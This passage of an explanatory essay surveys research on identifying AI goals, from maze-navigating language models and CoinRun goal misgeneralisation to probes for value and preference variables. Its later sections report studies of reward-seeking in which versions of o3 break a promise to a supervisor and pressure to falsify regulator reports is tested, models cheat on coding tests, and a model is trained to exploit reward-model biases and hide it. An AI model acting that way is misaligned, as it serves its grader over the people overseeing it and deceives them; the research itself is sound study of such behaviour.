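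Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a related case for looking inside. Shah had pointed out that even a creature twitching on the ground maximises some utility function, one that favours exactly those twitches. Grace replies that the creature may have actual preferences that conflict with its twitching. If it can notice the conflict and change, it will start to behave differently. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

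The cars are a strong example against judging a system by what it has done so far, but a weaker one against judging it by its complete policy, which includes what each couple would do later and how they would respond if somebody suggested a lake. The same is true of a system that behaves well for now to deceive its overseers, a case a commenter raised in response to Shimi's later post, because a complete policy would include its later behaviour too. Shimi answered that such a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, but he wasn't sure that anyone could detect the deception before then. Nobody has a complete policy for a large AI system, since even our robot, with one sensor and two possible readings, can receive more than a million sequences of readings in its first 20 seconds.

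## A language model finding its way through a grid

Nobody can write down a large language model's complete policy, but anyone can read every number inside the model if its developer has released it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. They had the model find its way through small mazes and compared its moves with the best possible moves. Then they searched its internal state for a map, a plan and an estimate of the distance left.

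Each maze is a square grid with 7 to 15 cells a side. The model receives the whole grid as text, with # for a wall, an underscore for an open cell, A for its own position and G for the goal. Its instructions are to get from A to G in as few steps as possible while avoiding walls. The model writes some reasoning, answers with a single move (up, down, left or right) and then receives the updated grid.

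The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. A move counted as right if it began a shortest path to G. The model got 97.3 per cent of moves right on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It got every move right in grids with no obstacles, but only 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. We would expect this pattern from a device that is trying to reach G with limited skill, but a device following a crude rule, such as "step towards G and go round anything in the way", would probably produce it too.

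Arghal and colleagues also mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. This is weaker evidence against a directional bias than it sounds. If the original grids had no preferred direction, a model biased towards the right would do worse on some mirrored grids and better on others, and the average would stay the same. The model's high accuracy is better evidence against such a bias.

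### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to G and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. A third set had two equally short routes to G, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

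One could conclude that the model has a second goal, collecting keys, which it weighs against reaching G quickly. Keys can't be only a tie-breaker between equally short routes, because the model sometimes took a longer route to reach one. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

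The model may also head for the key simply because it wrongly believes it needs the key. The prompt for these grids states that keys unlock doors and emphasizes that the model must pick up the key before it can open one, so a model that followed these instructions carelessly would take the key to be necessary. It would then have a false belief and no second goal, like the torpedo that turns towards a Foxer because it mistakes the Foxer for a ship.

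An experimenter could separate these explanations by deleting the instructions about doors, or by replacing the K with a letter that has no associations. Moving the key further from the route would show how many extra steps the model will take to reach it. Without such tests, the results show only that something about the key weakly attracts the model. In the grids without a door, 97.2 per cent of moves were right, and wrong moves towards the key made up about two in a hundred. A random move would also often lead towards the key, since two of the four directions do unless the key is in the same row or column as the model. A model that chose between the two routes at random would take the one with the key half the time.

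### A map in the activations

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. In this experiment, each cell of the grid had its own token. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations for the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a cell's coordinates, whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, or lay outside the grid. They then ran the trained probe on every cell of new grids and combined its predictions into a map of each grid.

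A non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The researchers take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But the linear probe could hardly have succeeded however the model encoded the grid, because it adds a score based on the activations to a score based on the coordinates. For any given set of activations, it can therefore only divide the grid into a few regions with straight borders, one for each type of cell, which cannot match a map with scattered walls. A separate linear probe for each cell would have been a fairer test.

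The non-linear probe was good at finding the goal and the agent, which are what matter for the task, but much worse at finding walls. Depending on grid size, it correctly labelled the goal's cell in 83 to 99 per cent of cases and the agent's in 72 to 100 per cent, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label. Its single best guess for each was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

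After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, but the next move became easier to recover. Another probe, trained to predict the next ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The best result for getting the first five moves all right was 7.3 per cent, from activations before the reasoning. Random guessing would do this about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a probe that had learned only that the model tends to keep going straight would also beat chance.

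### Does the model act on the map?

If the map is what the model believes about the grid, it could explain some of the model's mistakes, because a wrong move might be the right one on a map that has G in the wrong place. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

| Cells a side | Moves right in the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
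|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9 per cent, and the researchers conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures. Scores based on behaviour had made it hard to distinguish a device that has a different goal from one that is mistaken about where things are.

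The 57.9 per cent needs a comparison, though. In an open room two of the four moves are often right, so even a map with G in a random place would make many wrong moves look right. In the densest mazes, where few moves are right and the model makes most of its mistakes, the figure is only 37.4 per cent. The real grid also predicted the moves better than the decoded map at every size in the table. If the model were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues reply that the model's information about positions is imprecise, and that choosing one cell for the agent and one for G hides this. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but extra candidates also give any move more chances to count as right.

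Changing the activations is a more direct test. The researchers took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that the correct move was different in each. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. When they did this in a single layer, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts, even at the layer from which the probe had decoded the map most clearly. The move changed when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer.

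Replacing all the activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so we learn little from it about which internal variable matters. The failures in single layers don't rule out that the model uses the map, because other layers may hold copies of the same information. But we concluded that the corridor program's running total wasn't its goal because overwriting the total didn't change the program's moves. By the same standard, nobody has yet shown that GPT-OSS-20B uses the map that the probe recovers.

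### Where G is, and wanting to get there

Suppose further experiments confirm that the model has an internal map of the grid. The model would then have a belief about where G is. But a model told to stay away from G would need the same belief, so this belief alone would not show that the model has the goal of reaching G.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so, as well as which concepts are active inside it. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal, and these call for very different responses. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, the record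 might include the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen will probably win, and then the goal of moving the queen.

Chalmers separates two principles for deciding what an internal state represents. The first is information, or what the state correlates with, and the second is use, or how the state affects later processing and behaviour. Probes rely on information. To train one, researchers need to know the correct answers, which is easy when the question is whether a cell contains a wall. Chalmers writes that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals, because we would first need independent information about what the system's goals are.

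In the grid experiment, the goal came from the prompt, which contained the same instruction for every maze. A probe can only learn to recognise something that differs between its training examples, so no probe trained on these mazes could have found whatever makes the model head for G rather than away from it. An experimenter could keep the grid fixed and vary the instruction between "reach G", "avoid G" and "reach the top left corner". If some activations changed with the instruction but not with the grid, and copying them from one run to another redirected the model, they would be a much better candidate for the model's goal than anything in the map.

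Even then, one could describe the result in two ways. The model may acquire the goal of reaching G when it reads the prompt, or its only goal may be to follow prompts, with G as a parameter, like the number in the corridor program's variable *g*.

The closest thing to a utility function in the study is an estimate of the distance to G, because the value of a position in these grids, under the best policy, depends only on how many steps remain. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover that number. The probes' predictions were off by about three steps on average and accounted for 36 to 47 per cent of the variation in distance. If the model uses this estimate to choose moves, the estimate resembles the corridor program's value table, which measured how well the program was doing but wasn't its goal. Distance alone also doesn't determine whether being closer to G is better.

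### Variables that track success

Work from 2026 has found better candidates for a value variable in other language models. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would eventually answer a question correctly, using a prediction error much like the one in Q-learning. The probes needed less than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer. Xu and colleagues call these "value neurons", and call another small group "dopamine neurons" because they track how much each new paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) makes practical use of the same kind of information, with a small probe that estimates a model's expected reward during training.

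Setting the value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2 to 37 per cent, while scores on two tests of factual recall moved by less than four points. Removing the same number of neurons at random had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The drop in accuracy also doesn't establish that the neurons are a goal, because a model would get worse at mathematics whether it had lost its goal or its ability to do mathematics.

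Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, changed such a variable in both directions. They had the model Qwen3-8B process conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. For paragraphs written after the player had discovered the rule, they took the model's average activations after the point where the text satisfied the rule and subtracted the average activations before it. The difference is a direction in activation space. When they pushed the activations along this direction while the model worked on competition mathematics problems, the model backtracked less and more often wrote that its answer would be right. Pushing the other way had the opposite effects.

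This variable clearly affects behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues give good reasons to think that it tracks confidence that things are going well rather than how desirable something is. When they gave the model a list of words and raised the variable's value on one of them, the model did not choose that word more often. They also trained models always to pick a particular word. After training, that word had the highest value of the options in 36.2 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent, but another word still had the highest value in most trials.

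In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a variable that comes closer to the second question. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks and had it choose which to do. From its choices among thousands of tasks, they calculated a utility for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation with the utilities of 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Gemma chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time when the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for that task and subtracted it from those for the other, and about 1 per cent of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen.

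This is the strongest evidence here that a trained language model contains something like a utility. However, the researchers located only the score that a task receives. The utility function would be the whole computation that produces the score from a description of the task, and that remains unexplained. Gilg and colleagues also don't claim to have found the only such direction, since several directions at right angles to one another predict the choices. This isn't a problem if they all carry the same ranking, because we count equivalent functions as one, but it means nobody can point to a single place where the preference is.

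The correct answers for this probe came from the model's behaviour. In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, the researchers assigned the model a personal utility from outside and then found something inside the model that tracks it. This finding supplies the independent information that Chalmers asked for, but the internal reading rests on the same assumptions as the behavioural one. Gilg and colleagues assumed that the model chooses what it prefers. Someone who assumed that it chooses what it likes least, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the anti-rational planner, could accept every result and reverse the sign of the utility.

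The scores also depend on which character the model is playing. By default, the probe's scores were lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model was prompted to play an evil character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of underlying preferences that stayed the same across all the characters. An engineer reporting this model's goal would therefore have to specify the prompt.

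### Classifiers for goals

One could try to train a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems in general, without starting from a particular goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) was an early attempt. A policy can be produced by choosing one at random, or by choosing a reward function at random and then finding a near-optimal policy for it. The paper defines a policy as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it than the first. A stricter version compares sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations, with ordinary ones. Policies that do well on sparse rewards probably have to look further ahead.

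For small artificial worlds with ten states, the researchers could calculate optimal policies and train a classifier to tell them from random ones. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Language models required a substitute for this comparison, so the researchers trained some copies of Llama-2-7B on solutions to mathematics problems with a penalty for errors on every token, and others with a penalty on one randomly chosen token per solution. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds from their activations. It also worked on models trained with a different set of problems, and it placed models that had received penalties on ten tokens between the other two kinds.

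It is hard to see why this counts as detecting goals. Averaged over the random choices, a penalty on one token favours the same predictions as a penalty on all of them. Both kinds of model were therefore learning to do the same thing, though one kind learned from a less complete signal. Xu and Rivera showed that this difference in training leaves traces inside a model, but a classifier that recognises those traces doesn't show what the model is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything.

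Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a classifier could tell two goals apart. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from the networks' raw weights which task each had learned. Neither type of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals, but acknowledge that the result may reflect the limitations of the classifiers.

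That caveat seems to be the right explanation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 have the same effect as −2 and −3, because both pairs multiply the input by 6, but a linear classifier treats the two pairs as opposites. Networks with several layers have endless combinations like this. The information is still in the weights, because anyone who has them can run the network on examples of both tasks and see which one it does well. If it does equally well on both, we can't tell from its behaviour which task it learned either.

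So the experiment shows the risk of reading goals from raw weights without working out what the weights do. It has little bearing on the 2026 studies, which recorded activations while a model processed a known input and, in several cases, changed them to see the effect.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard also make two conceptual points, independent of their experiment, against looking for goals inside a device. The first is multiple realisability, which means that very different mechanisms can produce the same result. Two systems may both pursue cheese while having nothing in common internally, and a single system may have several mechanisms for pursuing it. A probe trained to detect the pursuit of cheese in one system may therefore fail in another.

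There is some evidence that one goal can have two different mechanisms. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on Qwen-3.5-122B's default character was essentially useless on a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and a probe trained on the sadist failed on the default character. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* reports that small models trained on grid navigation learned two fundamentally different algorithms, one of which used a map. But those models were trained on different tasks, from predicting random walks to finding shortest paths, so they aren't a clean example.

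Multiple realisability is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, but less of a problem for the internal account. Two lift programs can both compute waiting times, one in minutes and the other in seconds, with different variable names and in different programming languages. An engineer who knows how the first program works can't assume that the second has the same layout, but she can examine the second one too. A variable is the goal because of its role in the program, and she can test that role by changing the variable. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes intervention tests to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them.

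The second point is externalism, the view that what a state is about can depend on facts outside the device. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that is looking for cheese but is aware only of seeking something yellow, and an astronaut who is travelling to the Evening Star and therefore to Venus, whether or not she knows it. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, even a complete description of a device's internal state may leave out part of its goal.

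Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this. Researchers can include facts about the surroundings in what they interpret. They can restrict themselves to "narrow content", the part of an attitude's content that depends only on the system's internal states. Or they can use facts about the surroundings where they have them and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Such a description works well for the grid. Suppose a bug in the maze program ended each run at the cell to the left of the one marked G. GPT-OSS-20B would start each run in the same internal state as before, and it would still head for the marked cell. We can predict its moves by saying that it is trying to reach the cell marked G, and we need to look at the maze program only to find out whether getting there achieves anything.

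Chalmers also argues that researchers have an advantage with AI systems they have never had with people. The philosopher David Lewis posed the problem of working out everything a man called Karl believes and wants from a full physical description of him. Nobody could obtain such a description of a real person, but we can get very close to one for a language model, and we can run the model again under any conditions we like. Chalmers admits that no broad and reliable method yet exists for turning such a description into a list of goals. He thinks some progress is possible even without a complete theory of what makes a state a belief or a desire, and that trying to interpret AI systems may help produce such a theory.

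## Agents trained where two goals coincided

Two candidate goals may require the same actions throughout a device's training. The device then receives the same reward whichever goal it learns to pursue, so its success in training is not evidence for one over the other.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this situation in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the run and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The levels are randomly generated, so the agent can't memorise a route. During training, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

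The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal from the one its reward specified.

An agent that ignores coins will still get some by chance. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in view behind it.

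When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which coins were spread over the last fifth of the level and the agent learned to handle coins anywhere. So this kind of agent can learn to pursue the coin, but the original training did not require it to.

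Besides "go right", the agent's goal might have been to reach the end wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images from the game it did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. An engineer who read the reward function would report that the goal is the coin, one who examined the critic would report the wall, and one who watched the actor would report going right. The critic is the weakest of these as evidence about the finished agent, because it helps to train the actor but does not choose moves.

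One could also doubt that "go right" is a goal and not just a habit. Langosco and colleagues use Orseau's comparison between agents and devices, and count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent explanation predicts the behaviour better than the device explanation. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that always went to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they did not do it for CoinRun. The case for a goal there rests on how skilfully the agent gets past obstacles on its way to the right.

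### Cheese near the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside another of these networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 area in the same corner.

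This network was less consistent. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between paths to the cheese and to the corner, and it reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time. They could predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, so nearby cheese seemed to attract the network even if the path to it was long.

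"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. One could also say that it has a single utility function that values both the cheese and the top-right corner, and gives less weight to distant cheese. The predictions of the network's behaviour don't support one description over the other.

The network has 128 grids of activations, called channels, about halfway through. Eleven of them had high activations at the cheese's position. The researchers replaced these eleven channels with the same channels from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place. They could often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by raising one of the 32,768 activations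 in the 128 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to its position.

This is much stronger evidence that a network uses an internal map than anyone has for GPT-OSS-20B. The channels, which Mini and colleagues call goal representations, seem closer to a belief than to a goal, as a map of the grid does. Raising an activation made the network behave as if there were cheese in a new place, rather than making it pursue something else. The study found no corresponding circuit for the corner, although going to the corner is the behaviour that most needs explaining.

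### What a frog's tongue is for

A third answer to the teleological problem is that a device's goal is whatever it was selected, trained or built for. Philosophers have worked this answer out in detail for living things. If it is right, the engineer could learn her lift program's goal from its training records, and might not need to search its memory or study its log.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Larry Wright's 1976 formula for function. The function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. For example, we have hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Wright meant the formula to cover artefacts as well as organs, which makes it attractive for trained programs.

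Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through him, so by the formula that is its function. Wright later required the result to be beneficial in some way. Other philosophers keep only the part about selection, because a diseased heart still has the function of pumping even if it can't pump. Allowing for such failures is an advantage over the behaviourist account, which has trouble distinguishing a device that fails at its goal from one that succeeds at another.

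Ruth Millikan and others used functions of this kind to explain what inner states are about. The standard example is a frog that flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Some state in its visual system triggers the tongue, and that state might represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. If it represents the last of these, the frog makes no mistake when it swallows a pellet.

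Millikan's answer is "frog food". She looks at the system that uses the state, here the one that catches prey, and asks what had to be true when it helped the frog's ancestors survive. Snapping at small dark things helped only when they were food.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Jerry Fodor's objection that we could equally well attribute to the frog the concept of a small, dark, flying thing. Where frogs evolved, the small dark things that flew past were usually food, so frogs that snapped at them usually caught food. Millikan's test may also give the frog's state too specific a meaning. An infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow about".

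Fred Dretske described a similar case in bacteria that live on the sea floor. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and therefore down into the oxygen-free mud they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets are for finding oxygen-free mud, but not if they are for finding magnetic north.

### Two reward functions and one agent

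Several philosophers have extended this approach to language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, so that the function of a pattern of weights is whatever it did to reduce the model's errors in training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also uses the training process to determine what counts as success, and bases its account on the frog example.

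The coin agent's goal seems to be the coin, because training strengthened whatever led to reward, and the reward was for the coin.

A second designer could use the same levels and random numbers but give the reward of 10 for reaching the spot at the right-hand end of the level, whether or not a coin is there. Since the coin is always on that spot, both programs would give the reward at the same moments, every update to the two networks would be the same, and the finished agents would be identical bit for bit. Training alone therefore gives no reason to say that the agent's goal is the coin rather than the right-hand end.

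Someone who holds the historical view could reply that the history includes the reward functions, which would have given different rewards if the coin had been elsewhere. That would make the coin the first agent's goal and the end of the level the second agent's. Supporters of the historical view will not mind that two identical devices have different goals, because most of them accept that exact physical replicas can differ in what their mental states are about. But when we move the coin, both agents run past it, so the historical answer makes the wrong prediction about the first agent, even though it correctly identifies what each agent is for.

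An agent's training history does not explain which of two goals it will learn when both would have earned the same rewards. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its rewards had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the way this network learns.

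*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines a theory as indeterminate if it allows several answers in cases where science and common sense support only one. By that standard, allowing two goals may be less of a problem for a theory in the case of the coin agent than in the case of the frog, because common sense does not clearly favour either goal for the agent. This does not help an engineer who needs to know what the agent will do next.

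Language models have a more complicated training history. Developers first train them to predict the next token. In one common method, people then rate the model's answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate the ratings. They then train the first model to score well with the second. Predicting text, scoring well with the reward model and satisfying the raters all help to explain the final weights. Whenever the reward model's scores matched the raters' judgments, an answer that scored well also satisfied the raters, just as reaching the coin also meant reaching the end of the level.

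### How far past behaviour reaches

If the engineer only wants to know what her program will do in a new building, she may not need to know its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much she could predict from its past behaviour under generous assumptions. They assume that the AI acts as though it has a model of what causes what and picks the decision that this model rates best. They also assume that the observer can see the utility the AI is maximising, and that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its model is right about the effects of every decision in the familiar environment. A behaviourist can accept all this, because the model needn't correspond to anything inside the device.

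Many different models will fit the same past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider all of them and calculate the smallest advantage that one decision could have over another, in the AI's view, after a change to the environment. If even the smallest advantage is above zero, the AI will not choose the worse decision. If it isn't, some model that fits the data makes the "worse" decision at least as good. In the simplest case, with good and bad outcomes only, the formula is:

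smallest advantage of *d* over *d*\* = P_d(*z*, good) + P_d\*(*z*, bad) − 1

Here *z* is the circumstance that the change will impose on everyone. The first term is the probability, in the familiar environment, that *z* already holds and decision *d* turns out well. The second is the probability that *z* already holds and the alternative, *d*\*, turns out badly.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and it is at level 1 in 40 per cent of patients. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1.

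Treatment 1 could be the worse choice, despite looking like the obvious one, because nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent of patients respond when a drug changes their blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps none of them and treatment 0 helps them all, so treatment 1 works for 40 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. The formula gives the same gap: 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. It gives 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1. Neither result is above zero, so we can't rule out either treatment, even though we know exactly what the AI is trying to achieve and that it has made no mistakes so far.

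The formula is more useful if the new circumstance was already common. If 90 per cent of patients had started at level 1, and treatment 1 had helped all of them and treatment 0 none, the advantage of treatment 1 would have been at least 0.8. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

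They then relax the assumption that the observer can see the AI's utility. Suppose the AI has its own notion of health, which agrees with the official one at least 90 per cent of the time when the official outcome is good. The two results then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If we assume nothing about how the two notions are related, both results fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer learns nothing from past behaviour.

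An observer who assumed that the coin agent was maximising coins would have been wrong, even though the agent's behaviour agreed perfectly with that assumption on levels where the coin was at the end. A coin in the middle of a level also had zero probability in training, and in that case the formula gives −1 even if the observer has the right utility.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

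An observer who can't deduce what a device will do when two goals diverge can try to create a situation where they do. For the coin agent, that meant moving the coin. A language model may have learned either to do what people want or to get high scores from the program that grades it. To separate these goals, the observer can make the grader reward something other than what people want, but this works only if the model believes the grader has changed.

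Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of training for capability and without safety training. They could have stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, but models often recognise such statements as a test. Instead, they fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. A second copy of the same version got documents with the two wishes swapped. They call the procedure contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, and measure its result as a gap:

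grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* − rate of *f* when the grader wants the opposite

In both terms, the other party wants the reverse of what the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why the other party is necessary. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style of code. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, so its behaviour changed to suit a party it had no particular goal of pleasing.

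Most of the tests used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose from early to late in training against all three. The gaps between those three changed much less. The rise was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

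| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If we hold the model's beliefs fixed, each candidate goal implies a different row of results. A model whose only goal was to finish would break its promise in both columns, one whose only goal was to keep its word would break it in neither, and one whose goal was to serve the leadership would break it only in the second. The late version's results are close to what we would expect from a model whose goal was to serve the grader. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

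To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which party each copy served. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing copy slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, citing, among other reasons, that the original model already favoured the grader. They may well be right, but they could tell that something was wrong only because they knew the intended answer, which nobody knows for o3.

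The method did better on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

The no-go theorem for the robot allowed any beliefs, whereas here the researchers try to set one belief and see which goal predicts the resulting change in behaviour. They still have to assume that the model acts roughly sensibly on its beliefs and that the documents changed only the intended belief. The second assumption isn't quite true. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than the model had before fine-tuning, probably because so many of the documents discussed honesty. An effect shared by both copies can't easily explain a difference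 between them, but it means that their separate percentages don't reliably show how the original model behaves.

The test also can't determine why a model serves the grader. The model might pursue approval for its own sake or to avoid changes to its weights, and either aim would produce the same gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. "Please the grader" may therefore cover several goals that have coincided in every test so far.

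### A hidden objective that the examiners knew

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had also used invented documents in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), but to give a model a goal for other people to try to find. The documents described fictional biases in reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited other biases that it had only read about. This is equivalent to moving the coin, because a model that had learned only the rewarded habits would not be expected to add new ones.

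Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The unsuccessful team could only send the model prompts, while the others also had its weights and training data. The first clues were odd habits in the model's behaviour that had no obvious connection. Some investigators used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can label, and found features related to reward-model biases. The training data contained documents that described the biases outright. In later tests, a behavioural method also revealed a good deal. The researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, which may have worked because the model had learned concealment only as the assistant.

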